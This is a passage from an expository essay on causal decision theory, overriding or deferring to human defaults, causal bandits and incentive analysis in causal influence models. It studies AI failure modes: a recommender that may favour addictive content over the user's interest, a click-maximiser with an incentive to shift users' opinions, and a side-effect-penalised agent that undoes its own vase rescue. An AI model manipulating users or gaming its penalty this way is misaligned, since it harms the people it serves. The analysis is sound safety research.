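Suppose we add a craving to the example. 90 per cent of people with the gene have the craving, and 10 per cent of people without the gene do. Seven in eight people with the craving smoke, and one in eight people without it do, whether or not they have the gene. The smoking rates are the same as before, 80 per cent with the gene and 20 per cent without it. A woman who notices the craving should conclude that she has the gene with probability 0.9, and that her chance of cancer is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. Once she knows she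 has the craving, smoking or abstaining doesn't change either probability. Her conditional expected utility is −0.36 if she smokes and −0.46 if she abstains, so the evidential theory now agrees with the causal one in favouring smoking.

The defence works only if the agent's knowledge of its motives accounts for the whole correlation. A comment in the online discussion *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* suggests that it could fail because the gene might also weaken people's ability to resist the craving. Suppose that among people with the craving, 90 per cent of those with the gene smoke but only 30 per cent of those without it. For a woman with the craving, the probability that she has the gene rises from 0.90 to about 0.96 if she smokes and falls to about 0.56 if she abstains. Her conditional expected utility is about −0.39 if she smokes and −0.33 if she abstains, so the two theories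 again give different answers.

Stern gives a similar answer using Newcomb's problem. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the prediction depends only on her inclination, she can notice that inclination, and her choice then adds no further evidence about the prediction. But if the predictor can also foresee whether she will follow her inclination, introspection beforehand cannot remove the correlation between her choice and the prediction.

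These answers show that the defence does not work in every case. It may cover many realistic ones, because agents often know why they are inclined to act. The defence is weaker for an agent with little insight into its own motives, since the agent cannot condition on a craving it does not notice.

Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists, like evidentialists, should take only the opaque box. He reaches this result with "reflexive" decision models, which include the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause the agent's own action. Even people who agree that only causal influence matters can therefore reach different recommendations, depending on how much of the decision process their causal model represents.

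### When the agent and the user are different people

All of these cases concern a person who decides for herself. If the agent is somebody else, the agent's action may be unrelated to the hidden causes of the user's outcome, and then the evidential and causal theories agree. Suppose a stranger with no information about the woman's genes decides whether she will smoke. The stranger's decision is not evidence about her genes, so her chance of cancer is 0.30 whether or not she smokes. Both theories give an expected utility of −0.20 for smoking and −0.30 for abstaining.

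For the same reason, an evidentialist need not make the mistake in the opening clinic example. The records show that severe cases are more common among patients whom the clinic's doctors treated. A new agent that cannot see severity will not treat severe patients more often than mild ones. If it treats a patient, the probability that the case is severe is still 0.5, so its own conditional expected utilities are 0.65 for treating and 0.45 for not treating. Using the records' figures of 0.50 and 0.60 would be an error on either theory, because the doctors chose whom to treat differently from how the agent does.

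The two theories disagree again if the agent's choice shares a cause with the user's outcome. Suppose the woman's identical twin chooses for both of them, and the twin's choices depend on the gene as the woman's own would. If the twin decides that they will smoke, the probability that the woman has the gene is 0.8. The woman's expected utilities are the same as if she were choosing for herself, so the evidential theory favours abstaining and the causal theory favours smoking.

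A predictor can have the same effect without any shared biology. Suppose it has put $1,000,000 in the user's account if it predicted that her assistant would decline an extra $1,000 for her, and that it is right 99 per cent of the time whatever the assistant does. An evidential assistant declines, because it expects her to have $990,000 if it declines and $11,000 if it accepts. A causal assistant accepts, because the $1,000,000 is already either in the account or not, and accepting adds $1,000 in both cases. The disagreement doesn't depend on the user's preferences or her own choices.

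The expected utilities from acting and observing differ if the agent's action, given everything in x, is evidence about the user's prospects beyond its effects. This is less common when the agent and the user are separate parties, but it can still happen. The two expected utilities are equal if the agent follows a known rule that uses only x and independent chance, unless somebody has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction.

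The user may also learn something from the agent's choice. In the original clinic, a patient who does not know how ill she is expects to recover with probability 0.55. If her doctor, who can see how severe her disease is, prescribes the treatment, the probability that she is a severe case rises to 0.8 and her expected utility falls to 0.50. She should still accept the treatment, even though untreated patients do better, because her chance of recovery without treatment, given the prescription, is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30. Under both theories she should accept, provided that the evidentialist first takes account of the prescription and that her willingness to refuse does not itself depend on how ill she is.

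## When leaving the default in place beats every fixed action

An agent that overrules a doctor loses the information in her choice. If she knows more than the context x, the best fixed action is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the default.

### What the default policy knows

Write E[U_a | a′, x] for the average utility that action a would give to patients in context x for whom the default selects a′. Under the default these patients get a′, so the default's expected utility is

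E[U | x] = Σ_a P(a | x) E[U_a | a, x].

The earlier formula for the default had E[U_a | x] in place of E[U_a | a, x]. The first is the average result of a for everyone in context x, and the second is its average result for the patients who get it by default. Subtracting one formula from the other gives a selection term:

Σ_a P(a | x) (E[U_a | a, x] − E[U_a | x]).

It is positive if the default tends to give each action to patients who do unusually well with it.

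With two actions, the selection term equals the covariance between getting the first action and the benefit of getting it instead of the second. It therefore depends on whether the default matches treatments to the patients who gain most from them. In the clinic that treated its sickest patients, for example, the doctors could see how severe each case was, which helped them predict recovery. But treatment raised the recovery rate by 0.20 in severe and mild cases alike, so knowing the severity didn't help them choose a treatment. The selection term there is 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.65) + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.45) = 0.

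### A doctor who sees a sign

Suppose half of a clinic's patients respond only to treatment 1 and the other half only to treatment 2. The doctor can see a sign, such as the colour of a rash, that shows which treatment will work. She follows it for 90 per cent of the patients in each half and gives the rest the wrong treatment. The agent cannot see the sign, and patients care only about recovery.

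Either treatment cures half of the patients if everyone gets it, so E[U_1] = E[U_2] = 0.5. Under the default, each treatment cures 90 per cent of the patients who get it, so E[U] = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9.

An agent that compares only do(A = 1) and do(A = 2) finds that both have an expected utility of 0.5. Either action leaves the average patient 0.4 worse off than if the agent had not intervened. Choosing at random with the doctor's own probabilities doesn't help, because the choice then doesn't depend on the sign.

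The clinic's records make it tempting to prescribe one treatment for everyone, because 90 per cent of patients on each treatment recover.

The remedy is to include the null intervention do(∅), which leaves the default in place, among the agent's options. The agent's best expected utility is then the larger of E[U | x] and max_a E[U_a | x], which is never below the default's, whatever information the default uses.

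The agent can make this comparison separately in each context. Suppose that half of the patients are children, in whom the sign doesn't appear, and that treatment 1 works for 70 per cent of children and treatment 2 for the rest. If the doctor guesses at random for children, their recovery rate is 0.5 by default, compared with 0.7 under do(A = 1). The agent should prescribe treatment 1 for children and leave adults to the doctor, for an overall recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8. Leaving everyone to the doctor gives 0.7, and treatment 1 for everyone gives 0.6.

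Sometimes the records alone justify leaving the doctor's choice in place. Among adults, giving everyone treatment 1 can at best cure the patients who failed on treatment 2, who make up 5 per cent of the total, so E[U_1] is at most 0.95. At worst, treatment 1 would cure none of the patients who now get treatment 2, and E[U_1] would be 0.45. Even without a trial, the agent knows that overriding the doctor could gain at most 0.05 and lose as much as 0.45. *Improved bounds and inference on optimal regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2025) studies treatment rules for cases like this, where the data only put bounds on an effect.

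All of this assumes that the default stays the same once the agent is present. If the doctor looks less carefully because she expects the agent to catch her errors, and follows the sign for only 60 per cent of patients, do(∅) is worth 0.6, not the 0.9 from the old records.

### The greedy casino

Private information can also make the default worse than every fixed action. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), imagine a casino with two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time. Sober gamblers prefer machine 1 when the lights are off and machine 2 when they blink, and drunk gamblers do the reverse. The gamblers don't know this pattern, but the casino does, and its machines can detect who is drunk and adjust the odds.

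| Gambler | Lights | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 | Natural choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sober | off | 0.10 | 0.50 | machine 1 |
| sober | blinking | 0.50 | 0.10 | machine 2 |
| drunk | off | 0.40 | 0.20 | machine 2 |
| drunk | blinking | 0.20 | 0.40 | machine 1 |

The four rows are equally likely. Gamblers who follow their inclination win with probability (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 0.15. A gambler who always plays the same machine wins with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30, the legal minimum, whichever machine it is. An inspector who sends random players to random machines measures a win rate of 0.30 and passes the casino, even though ordinary customers win half as often.

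An agent that compares do(machine 1), do(machine 2) and do(∅) would pick one of the machines and win with probability 0.30. But a gambler who always plays the machine she doesn't feel like playing wins with probability (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40)/4 = 0.45. Even someone who knew the state of the lights and of the gambler could not do better.

### Conditioning on the intended action

Bareinboim and colleagues propose a rule that finds this strategy. In our notation, it picks

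argmax_a E[U_a | a′, x],

where a′ is now the action that the person intends to take. They call it the regret decision criterion, and one applies it as follows:

1. Let the person who makes the default choice reach a decision, and stop her before she acts.
2. Record the action a′ that she was about to take.
3. For every available action a, find the average utility that a gives to people in context x who intend a′.
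4. Take the action with the highest average.

A gambler about to play machine 1 must be in the first or the last row of the table. For people in those rows, machine 1 pays 0.15 on average and machine 2 pays 0.45, so she should switch. By the same calculation, a gambler who intends to play machine 2 should switch to machine 1. In the clinic with the sign, patients for whom the doctor intends treatment 1 recover with probability 0.9 if they get it and 0.1 if they get treatment 2, so under the rule she should give treatment 1 as intended.

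This rule never does worse than the default or any fixed action, because both are available within each group of people who share an intention. It may do better than both, as in the casino.

The intention comes before the action and the agent's choice doesn't affect it, so we can treat it as context. Dawid writes this variable as A*, the treatment for which a patient is selected. Asking about it then has a value of information, like any other test. That value is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 in the casino and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 in the clinic with the sign.

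### What one must measure

The rule needs an average for every pair of an intended action and an actual one. If the two are the same, ordinary records supply the figure, since E[U_a | a, x] = E[U | a, x]. If they differ, it is a counterfactual: how would people who were about to do a′ have fared with a? With only two actions, a randomized trial supplies the missing piece. The trial's average for a mixes people who intend a with people who intend a′, so

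E[U_a | a′, x] = (E[U_a | x] − P(a | x) E[U | a, x]) / P(a′ | x).

For a gambler who intends to play machine 1, the average on machine 2 is (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15)/0.5 = 0.45. Neither source of data is enough alone, because the average is 0.15 for both machines in the records and 0.30 for both in the trial, so each source suggests that the choice doesn't matter.

With three or more actions, this subtraction leaves more than one unknown, because each trial average mixes in several groups whose results nobody has observed. In that case, Bareinboim and colleagues randomize within each intention. They ask what the person is about to do, write it down, and assign an action at random. *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, by Raghavan and Bareinboim, points out that this procedure samples directly from a counterfactual distribution, something people commonly believe to be impossible. It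 works because the experimenter can observe both that a gambler intended to play machine 1 and that the same gambler then played machine 2. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, by Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, combines observational and experimental data to learn such rules faster.

The simulations in the casino paper indicate how much each part contributes. They use Thompson sampling, which tries each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best. Over 1,000 plays, a learner that ignored the gambler's intention had a cumulative regret of about 150, or 0.15 per play. It would never have improved, because the machines are equal on average. A learner that used the intention as context had a regret of 11. Bareinboim and colleagues' algorithm, which also starts from the casino's records and favours the option that looks better early on, had a regret of about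 1.

Going against one's inclination can be the best strategy even without ties like the casino's. In a second set of odds, machine 1 pays 0.40 to those who choose it and machine 2 pays 0.15, so machine 1 looks better in the records. In a trial, machine 2 does better, by 0.375 to 0.35. Going against one's inclination is again best, paying 0.60 to gamblers who intended machine 1 and 0.30 to those who intended machine 2, an average of 0.45.

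### Following, ignoring or reversing a doctor

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, apply the same idea to medicine. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to move a patient to intensive care. The doctor first states what she would do, and the algorithm bases its recommendation on her answer and the patient's recorded characteristics. The best rule of this kind does at least as well as the doctor, and they call it "superoptimal" because it also does at least as well as the best rule based on the recorded characteristics alone.

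For two treatments, they show that one can find the rule from three averages. Suppose that the doctor intends a′ and the alternative is a. Leaving her alone and giving everyone a have the same effect on patients for whom she intends a anyway. Any difference between the two policies therefore comes from patients for whom she intends a′:

E[U | x] − E[U_a | x] = P(a′ | x) (E[U_a′ | a′, x] − E[U_a | a′, x]).

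If the default has a higher average than giving everyone a, the agent should let a doctor who intends a′ proceed. If the default has a lower average, the agent should switch to a. Making this comparison for both intentions leads to three possible instructions.

| Default's average | Best rule in context x | Example (default; fixed actions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above both fixed actions | do what the doctor intends | the doctor with the sign (0.90; 0.50 and 0.50) |
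| between them | take the better fixed action, whatever she intends | the clinic with severe and mild cases (0.55; 0.45 and 0.65) |
| below both | do the opposite of what she intends | the casino (0.15; 0.30 and 0.30) |

The first row strengthens the case for do(∅). If there are only two actions and the default beats both in context x, no rule based on x and the intended action can do better than the default, so the agent can leave it in place without asking anyone what they intend.

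Stensrud and colleagues suggest a trial that would supply all three averages by assigning patients at random to intensive care, to no intensive care, or to whatever the doctor prefers. The result then requires that both treatments occur among each kind of patient, and that a treatment gives a patient the same outcome however it was chosen. The result can hold even if there are hidden common causes. If there are none, the doctor's intention adds no useful information and the rule reduces to the best action given x. A doctor who says her judgement beats such a rule because she sees things the records omit is therefore disputing the assumption that the records contain every common cause.

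If a study found that it was best to do the opposite of what a doctor intends, the sensible response would be to ask what she is getting wrong. Stensrud and colleagues give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician. In their account, women whom doctors expected to have complications went to elite teaching hospitals, where they were more likely to need surgery, often from physicians who had come from autopsies with unwashed hands. Reversing the admissions would have saved lives, but washing hands was a better solution.

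### An adviser who does worse than chance

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, ask whether an agent still needs human advice once it has learned everything about how its environment works. In their example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. She sees the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and wealth. The agent knows exactly how all of these affect the patient's health, but for reasons of privacy it sees only the corticosteroid level. Their tables imply these chances of good health at a single visit:

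| Corticosteroid level | Drug for everyone, or for nobody | Physician's choice | Opposite of her choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| high | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The physician does worse than a coin toss, but her intended choice is very useful to the agent, which can infer from it the combination of mood and wealth that determines which option is better. In a simulation over many visits, the physician alone scored 4,650. The agent scored about 12,160 without knowing her choice, hardly more than random treatment, and 19,650 when it did the opposite of what she intended.

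Zhang and Bareinboim prove that an agent that sees the human's intended action can always do at least as well as one that does not. They also prove that the two do equally well if the human's decision depends only on things the agent can observe. They conclude that human advice is "indispensable" if it contains information about what the agent cannot see, but this goes further than the theorems. For example, in the clinic with severe and mild cases, the doctors' choices reveal much about severity, but the agent gains nothing from them because treatment is best for everyone.

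Asking a person every time is burdensome, so the analysis also covers an agent that may consult the physician on only a limited share of occasions. With limits of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, the agent achieved about 11, 46 and 88 per cent of the gain from always asking. The benefit is roughly proportional to how often the agent asks in this example, where the physician's choice is equally informative at both corticosteroid levels. If advice mattered only for some patients, the agent could save its questions for them.

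These results come from invented tables in which the physician picks the worse option every time. They also assume that the physician's habits stay the same, which is the weakest point of any rule that uses intentions. Stensrud and colleagues warn that people may decide differently once they know an algorithm uses their answers. A gambler who learns that the agent will reverse her choice may name the machine she doesn't want. If a share s of gamblers does this, reversal pays 0.45 − 0.30s, which is less than a fixed machine pays once s exceeds one half. The payoff of a fixed action doesn't depend on what anyone says, so it is the safer choice if people are likely to adapt. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking doctors what they would have intended had they not seen the study's results.

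### Which variables to set and which to leave alone

An agent can often influence a situation at several points, and then it must decide at each one whether to intervene. Suppose that the doctor needs a long appointment to see the sign. In a long appointment she follows it 90 per cent of the time, and in a short one she guesses. Half of the appointments are long by default. The agent can set the length of the appointment, the treatment, both or neither:

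| What the agent sets | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 |
| a long appointment | 0.9 |
| the treatment | 0.5 |
| both | 0.5 |

The best plan is to give every patient a long appointment and let the doctor choose the treatment. If the agent instead controls everything it can, it does worse than if it had done nothing.

Lee and Bareinboim, in *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018), work out in general which sets of variables are worth setting. In one of their models, Z influences X, X influences the outcome Y, and a hidden variable U influences both Z and Y. U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the mechanisms are:

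- Z := 1 − U;
- X := Z;
- Y := 1 if X differs from U, and 0 otherwise.

If nobody intervenes, X always differs from U, so the average of Y is 1. If the agent sets X to 0 or 1, X differs from U only half the time and the average falls to 0.5. Setting Z has the same effect.

The graph alone doesn't settle the matter. If we change the last mechanism to Y := X + U and leave the rest as it was, the average without intervention is still 1, but setting X to 1 raises it to 1.5. What the graph can do is rule out some options in advance. For a chain in which Z affects Y only through X, the possibilities are:

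| Which variables share a hidden cause with Y | What could be the best plan |
| --- | --- |
| neither | set X |
| Z only | set X, or leave both alone |
| X only | set X, or set Z and leave X alone |
| both | set X, set Z, or leave both alone |

The appointments belong in the third row, with Z as their length and X as the treatment. Setting both variables is never necessary, since Z has no effect once X is fixed. Leaving both alone is never strictly best in that row, because the default value of Z contains no private information about Y.

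Lee and Bareinboim find such candidates in larger graphs by marking out a territory that the agent should leave alone:

1. Start with the outcome.
2. Add every variable that shares a hidden cause with something already in the territory.
3. Add every variable through which these affect the outcome.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the territory stops growing.

The agent then sets the variables just outside the territory that have arrows into it. In the appointments example, the territory starts with recovery and grows only to include the treatment, which shares a hidden cause with recovery. The only arrow from outside comes from the length of the appointment, so the agent should set that length. In the model with U, the hidden cause brings in Z, which brings in X because Z affects the outcome through X. No variables remain outside, so the candidate is do(∅).

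We find the other candidates by supposing that the agent has set some variable, deleting all arrows into it (including those from hidden causes) and repeating the procedure. Lee and Bareinboim prove that the complete list contains exactly the sets of variables that could be uniquely best under some mechanisms. To use the list, the agent must know the graph, including where the hidden causes are, but not the mechanisms. It still has to try the candidates to learn which is best and what values to set.

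In the simulations, the shorter list saved much experimenting. For a chain like the one in the appointments example, a learner restricted to the candidates had a cumulative regret of 16 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 43 for one that tried every combination. A learner that always set both variables reached 272 and could never find the best plan, because that plan wasn't among its options. With five variables to set, using the graph cut the options from 243 to 16 and the regret after 10,000 rounds from 1,469 to 91.

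A follow-up by Lee and Bareinboim (2018) covers systems in which the agent cannot control some variables. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (2025) considers an agent that may set only one variable but can choose its value using a rule based on what it observes. The paper identifies the smallest set of variables certain to include the best one to set. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* also discusses this problem, including soft interventions, for which the agent must decide what to observe as well as what to set.

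## Repeated decisions and other decision-makers

An agent that acts more than once has to choose its early actions with its later ones in mind. Suppose a patient has an infection, and a drug that treats it takes two weeks to work. Half of untreated patients survive. If the agent starts the drug but stops after a week, the infection returns in a worse form and only 40 per cent survive. A quarter of patients develop a rash in the first week. Among patients who complete the course, only 20 per cent of those with a rash survive, but all of those without one do. The patients care only about survival.

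The expected utility of starting the drug depends on what the agent will do in the second week, so we have to evaluate whole policies.

### Policies as mechanisms

A policy, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* defines it, is a sequence of decision rules that set each action using what the agent has observed and done so far. Here are four policies for the infection:

| Policy | Expected utility |
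| --- | --- |
| never start | 0.50 |
| start, then always stop | 0.40 |
| start, then always complete | 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80 |
| start, then complete unless there is a rash | 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85 |

We can find the best policy by working backwards. In the second week, stopping is better for patients with a rash (0.4 against 0.2) and completing is better for the others (1 against 0.4). Starting the drug is therefore worth 0.85, more than the 0.50 from no treatment. An agent that assumed nobody would continue the drug would estimate the value of starting it as 0.40 and leave the patient untreated.

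Working backwards also takes much less computation than comparing every possible rule. A yes-or-no decision that depends on ten yes-or-no observations has 2^1024 possible rules, but we can find the best one by choosing the best action in each of the 1,024 situations separately. With several decisions, this works if the agent remembers what it saw and did earlier.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, represent decision problems with a structural causal influence model (SCIM). This is an SCM in which some mechanisms are missing. It has:

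- chance variables, which have mechanisms and noise as usual;
- decision variables, which have no mechanism until the agent selects one;
- utility variables, which are numbers that depend on other variables and influence none.

An arrow into a decision variable means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before it decides. A policy for a decision D is a function d := π(pa_D, ε_D), where pa_D is what the agent observes and the noise ε_D allows it to randomise. Giving D this function turns the SCIM into an ordinary SCM. U is the sum of the utility variables, and its expected value under π, written E_π[U], is an average over noise states, as before.

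The interventions from earlier sections are all policies in this sense. A constant π gives do(A = a), the existing rule gives do(∅), and any other rule gives a soft intervention. Everitt and colleagues study models with one decision, but that decision can be to choose a whole policy, so their results also apply to some repeated problems.

### A recommender and its user

The utility variables in a SCIM normally represent the agent's utility. If the agent serves someone else, the model must also include a variable for that person's utility.

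Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe a recommender that tries to maximise the time a user spends watching. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the recommender can infer which. It shows her comedy, drama or something addictive. If the content matches her preference or is addictive, she watches and the recommender's utility J is 1. Otherwise she doesn't watch and J is 0.

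Two deterministic policies are optimal for the recommender. One always matches the user's preference, and the other always shows addictive content. To compare their value to her, suppose watching something she likes is worth 1, not watching is worth 0, and watching addictive content is worth −0.5 because she regrets the lost evening.

| Policy | E[J] (watching) | E[U] (user) |
| --- | --- | --- |
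| match her preference | 1 | 1 |
| always addictive | 1 | −0.5 |
| always comedy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The recommender is indifferent between its two optimal policies, but the user's expected utility differs by 1.5 between them. She would even be better off with a recommender that ignored her tastes and always showed comedy.

The tie also breaks easily, and in the wrong direction. If the recommender misjudged her preference 10 per cent of the time, matching would score 0.9 on J and addictive content would still score 1. The addictive policy would then be the only optimal one, while matching would give the user 0.9. (All of this assumes that her utility function stays the same whatever she watches.)

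Ward and colleagues also consider a user who is not tempted by addictive content, which they model by replacing the mechanism that determines whether she watches. If the recommender chooses its policy after this change, it will match her preference. If it chose the addictive policy beforehand and cannot revise it, she never watches. The effect of an intervention can depend on whether a decision-maker can adapt to it.

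### Which variables an optimal policy will affect

Before computing any averages, it would help to know which parts of the user's life an agent is likely to change. An early approach was to identify the variables the agent would like to control if it could. But *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under this approach, a chess program would have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no means of doing so.

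Everitt and colleagues therefore ask whether the agent gains utility through a variable that it can actually influence. Let Z be the variable and d an alternative decision. J_{Z_d} is the agent's utility if Z took the value it would have had under d, while everything else followed from the decision actually made. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on Z in context x if, for every optimal policy π, some d gives

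E_π[J_{Z_d} | x] ≠ E_π[J | x].

In their example, a system selects posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on. To test whether the system has an incentive to influence her opinions, we keep the posts it actually shows but give her the opinions that other posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system gets clicks partly through her opinions.

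This incentive can exist only if the causal graph has a path of arrows from the decision to Z and on to the agent's utility, so the graph can rule it out without any numbers. Whenever there is such a path, some choice of mechanisms and probabilities produces the incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, so that the system gains nothing by changing her mind.

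Her opinions may still change, because the posts influence them. An instrumental control incentive leaves out such side effects. The longer version of the paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, adds the concept of an impact incentive to include them. Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that an impact incentive covers an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence helps the agent or is a side effect. The longer version also covers response incentives, which concern the variables that influence the agent's decision under every optimal policy.

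The addition matters if the agent and the user are different people. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. By their test, he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. No path leads from the car to Bob's utility, so he has no instrumental control incentive on it. But if Alice is the user, the loss of the car may be the main reason her expected utility falls.

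For single decisions, Carey gives graphical criteria that rule out each kind of incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so. These criteria show where to look for effects on the user, but we still need the expected utilities to tell how large an effect is and whether it is good for her.

### Two baselines over time

To measure the agent's effect on the user, we also have to decide when the default policy starts. For a single action, the null intervention leaves one mechanism in place. With several actions, the default policy could run from the start, as if the agent had never been involved, or only from the present, after the agent has already acted.

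Return to the infection, and suppose that by default nobody gives the drug in either week. If the default runs from the start, the patient's expected utility is 0.5. If the agent has already started the drug and the default takes over now, treatment stops and her expected utility is 0.4. Suppose also that the rash is unrelated to whether she would have survived untreated. Her options in the second week then compare as follows:

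| Patient and action | Expected utility | Gain over default from the start | Gain over default from now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no rash, complete | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| no rash, stop | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| rash, complete | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| rash, stop | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |

The choice of baseline again leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, but it affects whether the agent counts as having made the user worse off. If the baseline is what would happen by default from now on, an agent that abandons a patient halfway through treatment doesn't count as making her worse off, because she would also have been abandoned by default.

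The gains over the default from now, summed over both weeks, equal the whole policy's gain over the default from the start. Starting the drug changes expected utility by 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, because the comparison assumes that the agent follows the default in the second week. Acting well in the second week adds an average of 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45, so the total gain is 0.35.

A rule applied to each step separately can still go wrong. If the agent may never lower expected utility below that of the default from now on, it cannot start the drug, even though the best policy that starts with the drug is much better than no treatment. If the baseline is instead never having started, the agent has no permitted action once a treated patient has a rash, because both of her options are then worse than that baseline.

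The default from the start is also harder to calculate once the agent has learned something. Suppose a strong immune system both causes the rash and fights the infection, so that 80 per cent of the patients who develop a rash would have survived untreated, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The overall rate is still 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. For a patient with a rash, stopping is now 0.4 worse than never starting, instead of 0.1. No trial can directly measure the untreated survival rate for patients with a rash, because the rash appears only in patients who took the drug. That rate is a counterfactual, so calculating it requires further assumptions about the mechanisms. A trial could measure the default from now, however, by stopping treatment for some patients at random.

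Research on side effects has compared similar baselines. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, consider agents whose designers cannot list everything that people care about. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty,

β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the world has departed from the baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. One of their measures, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent could reach each possible state.

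Researchers tested three baselines in small simulated worlds. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done everything except its latest action. "Doing nothing" has the same effect as switching the agent off, so the people and processes around it carry on.

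In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With relative reachability, discounted so that slower routes count as a loss, the agents behaved as follows:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| starting state | removes the sushi so that nobody eats it | saves the vase |
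| inaction from the start | leaves the sushi alone | saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| stepwise inaction | leaves the sushi alone | saves the vase |

The starting-state baseline penalises every lasting change, including changes other people make, so the agent interferes with the person eating the sushi. The baseline of inaction from the start avoids this, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the vase would have broken without the agent, so this baseline penalises the agent for as long as the saved vase survives. The agent therefore collects its reward for saving the vase and then undoes the rescue, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The stepwise baseline penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

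These failures occurred even though Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight values of β for each world. But the case against inaction from the start is weaker than the table suggests. Inaction from the start also worked well with a version of relative reachability that penalises only irreversible losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so isn't penalised. And an agent that maximised the user's utility would have no reason to put the vase back if she wanted it intact.

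Stepwise comparisons can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also has a vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by running both the actual world and the baseline forward without the agent and comparing their futures. The infection example does not need this correction because its utility depends on the final outcome.

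They also describe a problem they do not solve. If a car is on a winding road and its driver does nothing, it crashes. An agent driving the car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the spill does no damage compared with a crash. The same problem arises with the patient whose treatment stops halfway, because the outcome of doing nothing from now on is so bad that neglect looks harmless.

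A better default for the car would be to follow the road, although Krakovna and colleagues note that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. For the infection, we could assume that the clinic never starts the drug itself but will sensibly continue a course someone else has started. The default from now is then worth 0.85 on average after the first week. Starting the drug is a gain of 0.35, and abandoning a patient without a rash is a loss of 0.6. The default from the start is still worth 0.5. I would therefore prefer a default that responds to the situation the agent has created, if there is enough evidence about what the clinic would do.

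### When others respond

So far, we have assumed that other people follow fixed mechanisms. But people often choose their own policies and change them when they learn what the agent will do, like the doctor who examined patients less carefully because she expected the agent to catch her errors.

Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, study models with several decision-makers, each with their own utility. In one of their games, player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses L or R, and neither sees the other's action first. Each cell gives player 1's utility and then player 2's:

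| | L | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever player 2 does, player 1 gets 1 more from T than from B, so player 1 chooses T. Player 2 can work this out and replies with L, which gives her 1 instead of 0. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 gets 2 and neither player could do better by changing only their own policy.

Now suppose player 1 commits to tossing a fair coin to choose between T and B, and player 2 learns of this before she chooses. L would give her 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and R would give her 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. She chooses R, so player 1 gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5.

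If player 1 makes the same change secretly, player 2 still expects T and chooses L. Player 1 then gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Compared with the equilibrium, player 1 gains 1.5 from the change if player 2 knows about it and loses 0.5 if she does not.

| Player 1's policy | Does player 2 know? | Her reply | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T (equilibrium) | she expects it | L | 2 | 1 |
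| B | yes | R | 3 | 2 |
| B | no | L | 1 | 0 |
| T or B, equally likely | yes | R | 3.5 | 1 |
| T or B, equally likely | no | L | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| T with probability 2/3 | yes | R | 3.67 | 0.67 |

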